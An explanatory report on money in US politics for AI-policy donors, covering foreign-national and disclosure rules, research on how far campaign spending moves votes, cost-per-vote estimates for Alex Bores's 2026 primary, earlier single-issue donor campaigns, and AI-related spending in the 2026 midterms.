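Foreign nationals may not contribute to candidates, parties, PACs or super PACs, or pay for independent advertisements, in federal, state or local elections. The ban exempts permanent residents (green card holders) but covers researchers on temporary work visas such as the H-1B. Frontier labs recruit heavily abroad, and a researcher on such a visa could own $10 million in shares and be barred from giving any amount to a congressional candidate.

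A non-citizen also may not help decide how others spend election money. If she works for an advocacy nonprofit, she can write its policy papers but cannot help choose which races it enters. Routing money through an American relative would break both the ban on non-citizens' election spending and the ban on giving in another person's name. Campaign Legal Center alleged that pattern in a complaint about $3.5 million that reached a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Law & Crime's *Foreign billionaire used illegal 'straw donor' scheme to purchase pardon, complaint says*.

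A foreign national covered by the federal ban on foreign election spending can still give to charities, pay for lobbying, volunteer unpaid for a campaign, and give in her home country under its rules. The FEC concluded in 2021 that the federal ban does not cover ballot measures, though some states ban foreign spending on them. For a lab's foreign staff, lobbying and policy work may be the only large political uses of their money.

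### Disclosure and the Delaware companies

A super PAC must name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) generally does not have to, and the IRS stopped collecting the names of most 501(c)(4) donors in 2020. When a 501(c)(4) buys independent advertisements, it reports the spending to the FEC but has to identify only donors who gave to influence elections. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but usually not the nonprofit's donors. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) relayed a New York Times finding that at least $26 million behind a group of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit only weeks old.

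Timing can also hide donors. Lead Left PAC registered in April 2026 and spent in Democratic primaries, but its filings didn't reveal Republican money until June, after several of those primaries, according to IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026).

The best-known disclosure dispute in AI politics concerns who received the money. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint against American Mission and Think Big, the Republican and Democratic arms of Leading the Future. Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, yet the super PACs reported buying services from them ranging from television production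 to text messages, and Summit Ridge's invoices included banking fees.

Committees must report whom they pay. The complaint argues that these companies are extensions of the super PACs, not real suppliers, so the super PACs should have named the consultants and advertising firms that did the work. The complaint covered about $10.5 million in payments. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the total had passed $30 million by late October. It also lists $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern, nearly $39 million in all.

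Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that suppliers might be hidden because consultants fear criticism for opposing AI rules, or pressure from politicians who expect them to work for one party only, but this is a guess. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and nobody has ruled on the complaint.

The FEC can't currently issue rulings because it needs four commissioners to act and has two. It has been unable to open investigations or impose fines since May 2025, and its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Adav Noti, who runs Campaign Legal Center and was once a senior FEC lawyer, told CBS that the standstill had encouraged more groups to test the rules. An AI safety donor would be unwise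 to rely on the lack of enforcement, because the government has five years to seek civil penalties in court and a restored commission could still pursue most violations from 2026.

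## How far campaign spending changes votes

Political scientists know much more about whether money wins elections than about whether it influences politicians in office, because they can run randomised experiments on voters.

### Why fundraising totals mislead

Winning candidates have usually raised more than their opponents, but this doesn't prove the money won the race, because donors like to back likely winners, and the qualities that attract donors, such as experience and a good reputation, also attract voters. The correlation between money and votes can also understate the effect of spending. Bird and Peress (2025) explain in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* that a candidate may advertise in a state where she is weak, to improve her standing, or where she is strong, to build momentum.

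*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) shows how much a simple comparison can overstate the effect of advertising. The paper matches counts of television advertisements to county election results from 2000 to 2018. With presidential results adjusted only for the year, an advantage of 100 airings was associated with an extra 0.158 percentage points of the vote. The paper then compares neighbouring counties in the same state but in different media markets, the areas that local television stations serve. Voters in these counties are much alike but see different numbers of advertisements. In this comparison, the estimate fell to 0.018 points, about a ninth of the first figure.

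In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government spends and regulates. If donations reliably bought policy, companies should have given far more. The three researchers concluded that most donors give as a way of taking part in politics, much as they spend money on other things they enjoy. Scott Alexander took the small totals as a sign that a committed group could compete. The totals may also be small because companies with a great deal at stake have found the returns poor.

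### Letters, phone calls and canvassing

In a field experiment on persuasion, a campaign contacts a random group of voters, and researchers compare their votes with those of a similar group that was not contacted. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 such studies, including a few that relied on natural comparisons instead of random assignment. Contact during the last two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The average is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, and the upper end of the interval is about one for every 180. At the average rate, a campaign sending letters that cost $1 each would spend about $800 per vote gained.

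Few of the earlier experiments had precisely measured the effect of personal conversations, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies with Working America, a group that canvasses door to door. Voters first answered a long online survey that had no visible connection to the canvass. Canvassers then gave some of them a political message and others an unrelated one, and both groups answered further surveys. Close to the 2016 election, the average effect on vote choice was again zero. The canvassers were competent enough to raise turnout by nearly two percentage points in North Carolina.

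Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election already have a party label to follow and have learned whatever else they care to know from the news, so a leaflet in October adds little. Persuasion is easier earlier in the year, as this explanation predicts, but the gains fade. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the increase had disappeared by election day. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about $2 million of television and radio advertising across media markets early in a 2006 campaign for governor. The television advertisements worked at first, but their effect was gone within a week.

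The general finding had two exceptions. Campaigns could win votes when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and they invested heavily in finding voters who disagreed with him. They could also use early experiments to identify voters they could persuade. The two researchers reported for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017) that this kind of targeting gained Working America 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. That estimate comes from a weaker design than the randomised experiments, and few campaigns have the money or skill to copy the method.

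### Advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The experiments ran over 29 weeks and included about 34,000 people, with a comparison group that watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement changed its target's popularity by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had expected some advertisements to work very well on some people, but found little sign of this. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and independents were no easier to move than partisans.

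These were surveys taken moments after viewing, and nearly everyone already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. But a study of online advertising that measured real votes had a similar result. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements that users saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts that received them.

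In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements and reached a somewhat different conclusion. According to Bird and Peress's summary, the effects varied a great deal, with some evidence that advertisements contrasting two candidates worked better and purely positive ones worse. If that is right, a network that tests many advertisements and airs only the best should get more for its money than the average effects imply.

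Television also becomes more effective as the office becomes less prominent. The table gives the estimates that Sides and colleagues made for general elections.

| Office | Points gained per 100 extra airings, all counties | Points gained per 100 extra airings, border counties |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| US Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| US House | 0.091 | 0.084 |
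| State attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 |

They estimated that gaining one vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At that rate, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to have decided several recent contests. They also found little sign that returns diminish except at very high levels of advertising.

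Kalla and Broockman's results conflict less with the border-county estimates than they seem to. By those estimates, a party that went from one of the largest advertising deficits in the data to one of the largest advantages would gain about half a point of vote share in a presidential race, 0.9 points in a House race and 1.35 in a governor's race. Experiments on single letters or visits, many of them with a few thousand voters, can easily miss effects of that size. Both sets of results imply that advertising decides close elections but rarely others.

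### Primaries and little-known candidates

The case for spending on primaries uses the same reasoning about party labels. Primary candidates share a party, so voters cannot use the label to choose between them. Voters also know less about a first-time candidate than about a president, and a new fact changes a voter's opinion more when they know little about the candidate.

The evidence that primary voters are easier to persuade is weaker than the argument for it. Kalla and Broockman estimated an average effect of 4.51 points in primaries. They call this significant, but their interval includes zero, running from −1.40 to 10.42. The seven estimates behind the average range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 for a visit from the candidate. Their best single case is Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where canvassing raised support for the endorsed candidate by about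 11 points, measured a week later. Their estimate for ballot measures, which also lack party labels, is firmer, at 3.23 points.

Results from presidential primaries are less encouraging. Coppock and colleagues found advertisements no more effective in the primaries than in the general election. Bird and Peress used surveys of over 800,000 people between 2000 and 2016 to study voters who saw a campaign's advertisements only because their television market reached into a state that was about to vote. In an evenly matched two-person race, showing everybody ten more positive advertisements raised a candidate's share by 1.7 to 3.0 points, which is about the same as in general elections or somewhat less. Presidential contenders are usually better known than House candidates, so advertising may well have more effect in a House primary, but nobody in this research has measured that well.

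Bird and Peress also found that attacks hurt only candidates who were already polling well. Candidates with low support tended to gain, apparently because voters took an attack as a sign that rivals considered the candidate serious. An industry network that attacks an obscure safety advocate could therefore help her.

### What a gift to Alex Bores was worth

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, whose working group advises safety donors, estimated how much a donation would help Alex Bores on the day he announced his run for Congress. New York's 12th district is so Democratic that the primary would decide who won the seat. Neyman thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning the primary. Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, was the favourite, and Erik Bottcher, a city council member, was the third main candidate.

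Extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by a smaller number. Neyman therefore asked how likely Bores was to lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, and how much 1,000 extra votes would cost.

| Input | Neyman's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | $100 for a typical primary, tripled for a rich and expensive district |
| Turnout | 90,000 | Recent primaries in the district |
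| Gap between first and second | Anything from 0 to 30 points, all equally likely | Hard to forecast so early |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2/3 | Three main candidates |
| Chance that he is second, if it is close | 1/2 | Symmetry |
| Value of early money | 2.5 times on launch day, 2 times for the rest of 2025 | Political operatives' estimates |
| Loss from opponents' response | 10% | His own guess |

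The calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance that the top two finish within one point of each other is 1/30. Multiplying by 2/3 and 1/2 gives a 1/90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores loses by less than a point.
2. Neyman also ran a simulation that drew vote shares at random around his forecast (Lasher 35%, Bores 25%, Bottcher 15%, others 25%). It gave 1.45%, which he used.
3. A thousand votes are 1.1% of a 90,000 turnout, a little more than a point, so the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 is about 1.6%.
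4. Buying 1,000 votes at $300 each costs $300,000. Dividing by 1.6 gives about $190,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning.
5. Early money counts for more, so the price falls to about $75,000 on launch day and $95,000 later in 2025.
6. Allowing for the opponents' response raises these to about $85,000 and $105,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier for early money. Unions and elected officials prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and a large first-day fundraising total helps a candidate look that way. Neyman had heard multipliers of two to four from operatives and used two, because operatives have a reason to make donors hurry. Without any multiplier, the price would be about $210,000.

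He derived the 10% from a guess about Leading the Future's spending. He expected that if Bores raised an extra $1 million, the network would spend about $300,000 more in the 80% of cases where it would have entered the race anyway, and would enter with $2 million in another 5% of cases. That comes to $340,000 on average. He valued a super PAC's dollar at a quarter of an early donor's, so the extra spending would cancel $85,000 of the million, or 8.5%, which he rounded up.

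A $7,000 gift on launch day would thus have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points. Half of it was reserved for the general election, so in the primary that half could only make the campaign's fundraising total look better. The campaign would have to return that half if Bores lost the primary, so at a 20% chance of winning, the gift's expected cost was $4,200.

To judge whether this was a good use of money, Neyman estimated the value of the seat. He supposed that wise government decisions would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points compared with unwise ones, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result to account for the chance that Bores would later hold a higher office. On these assumptions, electing Bores would reduce the risk by 1 in 5,000. At $85,000 a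 point, an entire seat would notionally cost $8.5 million. He guessed that the same sum could start about ten careers in AI policy, which he thought would probably do substantially less good.

None of those last numbers is based on measurement, and a tenfold change in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. The election half of the model is easier to check.

### Dickens's ranges

A few weeks later, Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the election half of Neyman's calculation. He thought its structure was sound. His main objection was to Neyman's use of single numbers for uncertain quantities, so he replaced most of them with ranges and computed a range for the result.

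By Dickens's calculation, Neyman estimated the cost per point at roughly $49,000 to $210,000 for a gift made after launch day but still in 2025. Dickens's own estimate was $36,000 to $380,000. Each range was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true figure.

Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. Neyman had based his $100 estimate on intuition and on numbers that experts mention in conversation. Dickens searched for 15 minutes and found a study of 1990s general elections that estimated $145 per vote, and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. He kept $300 as his central estimate for New York, but made the upper end of his middle range ten times the lower end. He thought five to ten more hours of reading could narrow the range.

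Sides and colleagues estimate that one more vote costs $125 to $365, which suggests that $300 was reasonable, though their estimates are for general elections. These estimates are harder to reconcile with Neyman's view that votes are much cheaper to win in primaries. He guessed that one more vote in a close House general election costs about $2,500 in television advertising, more than 12 times their figure for the Senate. If Sides and colleagues are right, donors have less reason to concentrate on primaries.

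Dickens also suspected that 10% was too small an allowance for the opponents' response, but had no evidence for a better number. Super PACs can advertise for or against particular candidates, contrary to his claim, but their money goes less far because they pay more for airtime.

### The update and the result

Neyman revised his figures two months before the vote. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) he raised Bores's chance to 30% and lowered the effect of a $3,500 gift from about 12 votes to about five, so a vote now cost $700. The new estimate was that $3,500 would add a little over 0.01 points to Bores's chance, against 0.04 on launch day. Three changes account for the drop:

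- Gifts could no longer impress endorsers, which divided the value by 2.5.
- The race looked more likely to be close, which multiplied it by 1.5.
- Both Bores and outside groups had more money than Neyman had expected, and he had become slightly more doubtful about campaign spending in general. Together these divided it by 2.5 again.

A percentage point of winning probability therefore cost roughly $300,000 in April, over three times the October price. If the multiplier for early money is right, donors who gave on launch day got better value, but nobody has tested that multiplier.

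In October, Neyman's model treated an attack by Leading the Future as harmful to Bores. By April, he thought that about $2.5 million of attack advertisements had improved Bores's chances, because national newspapers and podcasts covered him as the man AI billionaires wanted to stop. That fits what Bird and Peress found about low-polling candidates. But this is one observer's interpretation of one race, and he was urging people to donate.

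Bores's loss in June is little evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since a candidate with a 30% chance of winning loses 70% of the time. The loss also doesn't disprove the claim that donations helped, because most donations to a candidate in a race that looks close don't change the outcome. The model already included this assumption. On launch day, its estimate of the chance that 1,000 more votes would be decisive was only about 1.6%.

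A narrow loss would support Neyman's belief that the race could be close, but it would not show what a vote costs, because nobody can observe the same primary with less spending. At the April price of $700 per vote, making up a deficit of 1,000 votes would have taken $700,000, or 200 more donors giving the $3,500 maximum. Making up a deficit of 4,500 votes, five points on a turnout of 90,000, would have taken $3.15 million even if the price had stayed the same.

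The total spending is more informative than the result. At $300 a vote, the $19 million that Leicht cited would have gained about 63,000 votes, roughly 70% of the turnout Neyman had expected. Even at $700 a vote, it would have gained 27,000. Opposing money may have cancelled some of the effect, but the later dollars almost certainly achieved far less than the early ones. A cost per vote that is accurate for a $7,000 donor is therefore a poor guide for someone with $10 million to spend on one seat.

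The model also leaves out what other politicians learn from the race. Neyman expected them to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, even though the two results would be almost the same evidence of Leading the Future's power over voters. If he is right, the votes that would have turned a narrow loss into a win were worth more than the seat alone.

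## What earlier single-issue donors bought

Field experiments on voters cannot test whether legislators vote differently after seeing a colleague lose. Donors on other issues have tried to produce that effect, and there are records of what they spent and which laws followed. How much the money contributed to those laws is always partly a judgement, because nobody can rerun the campaigns without it.

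### Fairshake

Fairshake is the crypto industry's network of three super PACs, backed mainly by the exchange Coinbase, the payments firm Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry's donors are closely following its model. The crypto industry spent $134 million on the 2024 elections, according to Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026).

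The network set out to frighten politicians. A former Coinbase employee quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) said it had almost no interest in explaining crypto and was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning re-election. It spent about $10 million to defeat Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, although she had taken no real position on crypto. In Ohio, it spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent about $20 million supporting Democrats in Arizona and Michigan, so both parties had something to gain from being friendly to crypto.

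Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate that year, but it often joined races that others were already funding. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) found that donors tied to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also spent in 61 of Fairshake's 65 races. Fairshake's spokesman denied that it took cues from AIPAC. Ohio is a better test, since AIPAC did not spend against Brown there. He lost by about 210,000 votes. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races, $40 million would gain 200,000 votes, nearly the whole margin. But Brown would probably have lost anyway, because super PACs pay more for airtime, the race was already saturated with advertising, and Donald Trump carried the state by 11 points on the same day.

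In July 2025 the crypto industry got the GENIUS Act, the first federal rules for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how House Democrats voted on it. Each extra $1,000 from crypto interests was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote, and $100,000 with odds about 22% higher. Some of that association must reflect donors choosing lawmakers who already agreed with them.

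Comparing votes before and after the 2024 election suggests a smaller effect. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill setting rules for crypto markets, and in July 2025, 78 voted for its successor, the Clarity Act. But the threat may already have influenced the first vote, since Fairshake's campaign against Porter was over by March 2024. In the Senate, the GENIUS Act passed with 68 votes, 18 of them from Democrats. If nine of those Democrats had refused, a filibuster could have stopped it. It is plausible but unproven that the money swayed that many.

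Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and did worse. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of $154.5 million in spending backed losers. Small gifts to safe candidates reward loyalty and raise the win rate. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million supported winners, though they may have picked primaries they expected to win.

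The biggest loss was in Ohio, where Brown ran again. Crypto groups spent $64 million against him, 60% more than in 2024, and he won 49.7% to 45.5%, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. His margin was eight points better than in 2024. He faced a different opponent and a weaker national Republican party, so comparing the two races doesn't isolate the effect of the spending, but the political climate outweighed the extra $24 million.

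The crypto industry now faces a Democratic Congress. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the Fairshake network had spent about $36 million opposing Democrats and $30 million supporting them. In March, Noosphere had warned that a Democratic House would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions trying to defeat its members. Still, even Brown softened a little during the campaign, telling the New York Times that crypto had a role in the economy.

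### Two campaigns that lasted one season

Protect Our Future was a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, funded in 2022 to elect Democrats who would work on preventing pandemics. It spent over $10 million on Carrick Flynn, the candidate Kaufman had supported, in the primary for a new House seat in Oregon. His advertisements were mostly about his childhood and jobs, while the local press and his rivals talked about the crypto billionaire backing him. Flynn, who had never held office, lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by 18% to 37%. He received about 13,000 votes, so the PAC spent some $800 per vote, even if it deserves credit for every one.

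Most of the PAC's other candidates won, usually as favourites in safe Democratic seats. Congress never funded most of the $65 billion pandemic plan the White House proposed in 2021. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, prosecutors showed that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for political gifts. The PAC's clearest legacy may be an unintended one, as one of its winners, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

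Mayday PAC failed more quietly. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded it in 2014 to elect a Congress that would reduce the influence of money on politics. He raised about $10 million, much of it from small donors, whose gifts were matched by richer donors. The PAC backed eight candidates, and the two who won were already heavy favourites. It spent about $2 million against Fred Upton, a powerful Michigan Republican, who won by 15 points. Other members of Congress had no reason to fear a group that lost this often, and they did not adopt Lessig's proposals.

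### Steyer on climate, Bloomberg on guns

Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, put $74 million into the 2014 midterms, according to *Climate Change Activists Come Up Short In Midterm Elections* (Overby, 2014). His super PAC attacked Republicans on climate change in seven major races, and its side won three. Even those wins are doubtful evidence that the spending worked. In Pennsylvania, the defeated governor was already unpopular, and the pollster G. Terry Madonna thought global warming was hardly a factor, according to *Tom Steyer gets little payoff for millions spent on green issues* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Steyer said he didn't regret any of the spending and called it the start of a longer effort.

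He achieved more through ballot measures. In 2012 he spent about $30 million on a California measure that closed a corporate tax loophole and used part of the revenue for energy efficiency. It met hardly any organised opposition and passed with 61%. In 2018 he supported nearly identical measures in Arizona and Nevada that would require utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Arizona's utilities ran a $31 million campaign against theirs, according to Fischer (2018), and early returns reported in the Phoenix New Times showed 69% voting no. Nevada's main utility stayed neutral, and voters there approved the measure with 59%. Since the donor and year were the same and the policies nearly identical, the utilities' opposition in Arizona probably explains much of the difference.

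Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, has funded gun control since 2006, mainly through the group now called Everytown. His spending helped defeat a House candidate with a good rating from the National Rifle Association (NRA) in a 2013 Illinois primary, but weeks later a Senate bill on background checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Everytown then turned to the states. In 2016 it paid for much of the campaign for Nevada's Question 1, which extended background checks to private gun sales. Supporters raised $19.8 million and opponents $6.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure campaign finance, 2016*. The measure passed by about 10,000 votes, but the attorney general then declared it unenforceable. Democrats fixed the law in 2019, after winning the governorship. Maine voters rejected a similar measure on the day Nevada's passed.

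In 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law, its first significant one in almost 30 years. The shooting moved the senators, but Everytown can fairly claim to have had lobbyists and volunteers in place when it happened, and the NRA had by then weakened itself with financial scandals.

### The marriage campaign

The foundations that supported same-sex marriage spent about $153 million between 2004 and 2015, according to their own retrospective. Many worked through a pooled fund, the Civil Marriage Collaborative, which paid state groups to do public education, organising and message research. Lawyers brought cases in friendly states while these groups tried to raise support elsewhere.

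About thirty states voted against same-sex marriage before any voted for it. After California voters banned it in 2008, researchers paid by donors to the marriage campaign concluded that talk of rights and benefits did little to persuade undecided voters, who responded better to couples describing love and commitment. Maine voters rejected same-sex marriage by 53% to 47% in 2009 and approved it by the same margin in 2012. This is a rough before-and-after comparison, because opinion was also moving nationally and turnout was higher in 2012.

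Individuals paid for the election work. The New York senate rejected a same-sex marriage bill in 2009. A committee linked to Tim Gill, a software millionaire, then spent less than $1 million helping to unseat three senators who had voted no. The senate passed the bill in 2011 by 33 to 29. Among the cases here, this is probably the cheapest political spending that plausibly changed a law, though the governor also pushed hard for the bill.

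The Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide in 2015, when support in Gallup's polls had reached 60%, up from 42% in 2004. Support also rose in countries without an American-style campaign, and courts rather than voters settled the question in most states. Donors' money probably brought the result forward by some years, but it is unlikely to have caused the shift in opinion by itself.

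### The billion-dollar test

Bloomberg and Steyer also ran in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money in roughly a hundred days. He rose from around 3% in national polls to the mid-teens, did badly in his first debate and won only the American Samoa caucus. Steyer spent $342 million and won no delegates. That autumn Bloomberg spent about $100 million in Florida to support Joe Biden, and Trump won the state by a larger margin than in 2016.

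Steyer ran again in 2026, this time for governor of California, and spent $216 million of his own money. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Tom Steyer’s $216-million gubernatorial bid failed* (2026) described a similar path. He rose from 1% to 19% in the polls, then stalled and finished third, about 200,000 votes short of the November ballot. He had spent about $114 per vote. If further votes had cost the same, another $23 million would have put him on the ballot. Sheri Sadler, who bought advertising for his presidential campaign, thinks that voters who see too many advertisements feel the candidate is trying to buy them.

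Steyer's loss may have other explanations. *Why Democrats rejected 'class traitor' Steyer in California* (Weigel, 2026) points to Democrats who feared that two Republicans would advance and rallied behind Xavier Becerra. Steyer blamed $55 million of corporate spending against him. Self-funded candidates can also win, as J. B. Pritzker did in 2018 when he spent $171 million of his own money and became governor of Illinois. Bloomberg and Steyer quickly bought recognition, but spending hundreds of millions more did little, which should worry anyone hoping to put a billion dollars into a few races.

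### What separated the successes

| Campaign | Duration | Main opponent | Change in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Since 2023 | Consumer advocates, then also banks | Stablecoin law; wider bill blocked |
| Protect Our Future | One primary season | None organised | None |
| Mayday PAC | One election | Incumbents in both parties | None |
| Steyer on climate | Since 2010 | Oil companies and utilities | Some state measures |
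| Bloomberg on guns | Since 2006 | NRA | State background checks; modest federal law |
| Marriage funders | 2004–2015 | Religious conservatives | Legal nationwide |

Punishing or rewarding politicians over one issue seems to have helped Fairshake in 2024 and the same-sex marriage campaign in New York, but Steyer and Lessig got little from the same method. A threat works only if the target loses and other politicians blame the donor's money. Whether the money caused the loss matters less, so a donor can quickly build a reputation like Fairshake's and easily lose it.

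The marriage campaign fits the idea that patient funding succeeds, and gun control fits it less well. But Fairshake got its law within two years of starting. Patient funding also failed on campaign finance reform, Lessig's own issue. Foundations spent more than $100 million on it over a decade and won a major law in 2002, but the Supreme Court undid much of that law in *Citizens United*.

Working in the states let the marriage and gun campaigns win something when they could not make progress in Congress, and learn from failures that cost little. Fairshake, however, did not work at the state level. And Nevada's background check law had no effect for two years because a state official would not enforce it.

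Public opinion was already moving toward same-sex marriage, which helped the donors who funded that campaign. Public support was not enough on guns, since the Senate blocked background checks in 2013 when roughly nine in ten Americans supported them. Crypto donors succeeded even though most voters ignored the issue. The number of people who agree seems to matter less than the number who will change their vote over the issue.

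The last factor, an opponent who cares less, fits these cases best. Ferguson and colleagues report that the GENIUS Act's ban on paying interest to stablecoin holders was a major reason banks didn't fight the bill hard. The dispute over interest then reopened, and in September 2026 Senate Democrats blocked the Clarity Act. Steyer's two 2018 measures fit the same pattern. There are exceptions. The NRA cared intensely about Nevada's Question 1 and lost narrowly to a side with three times its money. Pandemic prevention had no organised opponent, but Protect Our Future still got nothing because few legislators cared about the issue either. Safety donors face a harder case, since AI companies and their investors care a great deal.

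Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, and these six are not a fair sample. People remember them because they ended spectacularly or had a famous founder. Lists like this omit the donor who spent $5 million on an obscure issue and lost, and the one who quietly paid for a useful amendment. Much of the evidence also comes from the winners. Funders produced the best-known account of the marriage campaign's spending, and Fairshake's spokesmen supplied its win rates. A better test would take every single-issue committee above a certain size in one election and follow its cause for ten years. The success rate would probably be lower than these cases suggest.

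## AI money in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent tens of millions of dollars. More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, and little went to the close races that decided control of Congress in November.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for AI election spending range from $72 million to about $117 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses the lowest, $72.3 million, from Transformer's campaign finance tracker as of 6 November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Stan wrote a day before Transformer's count, so later spending cannot explain White's higher total. The two trackers probably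 cover different lists of committees.

The highest total is the sum of two figures from the Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit: more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

| Side | Independent spending in FEC filings | Larger figures for the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | $27.9 million | Leading the Future: at least $54 million |
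| Stronger safeguards | $44.4 million | Public First: over $63 million |
| Total | $72.3 million | About $117 million |

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the FEC column also includes groups outside the two networks. Most of the gap seems to arise because the two counts define spending differently. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the site takes independent expenditures from Schedule E, the form on which committees list what they spent for or against each federal candidate. Schedule E leaves out salaries, polling, issue advertising and state races. Leading the Future's $2 million or more for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, would therefore appear only in the larger figure.

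Leading the Future said in April that it had raised over $140 million, but some of that was only pledged. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found $75 million from the network's main donors in FEC records. Subtracting $54 million leaves $21 million, and Stan reported that the network finished with just over $20 million. The $54 million is therefore probably close to its total spending, including overheads. Only about half of that went on reported advertising for or against federal candidates.

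Adding up the committees' own reports can also count money twice, once when one committee transfers it to another and again when the second committee spends it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future moved $20 million to its two party arms in the second quarter.

Public First's $63 million total is harder to check. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's half could not be used for election work, and the other $40 million would not cover the total. The rest presumably came from gifts directly to the super PACs, or went on issue advertising that the law does not count as election spending. The group's spokesman did not answer when Transformer asked whether an earlier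 claim of nearly $50 million referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs.

The FEC figures are the better guide to election spending because outsiders can check them. They are still provisional, since reports on the last weeks of the campaign were not due until 3 December. By these figures, groups favouring stronger safeguards outspent the industry's groups by about 60%, although many of their supporters had expected the industry to have more money. Both sides spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections.

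### Who paid

Most of Leading the Future's money came from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, and from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, who together gave $50 million. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway also contributed.

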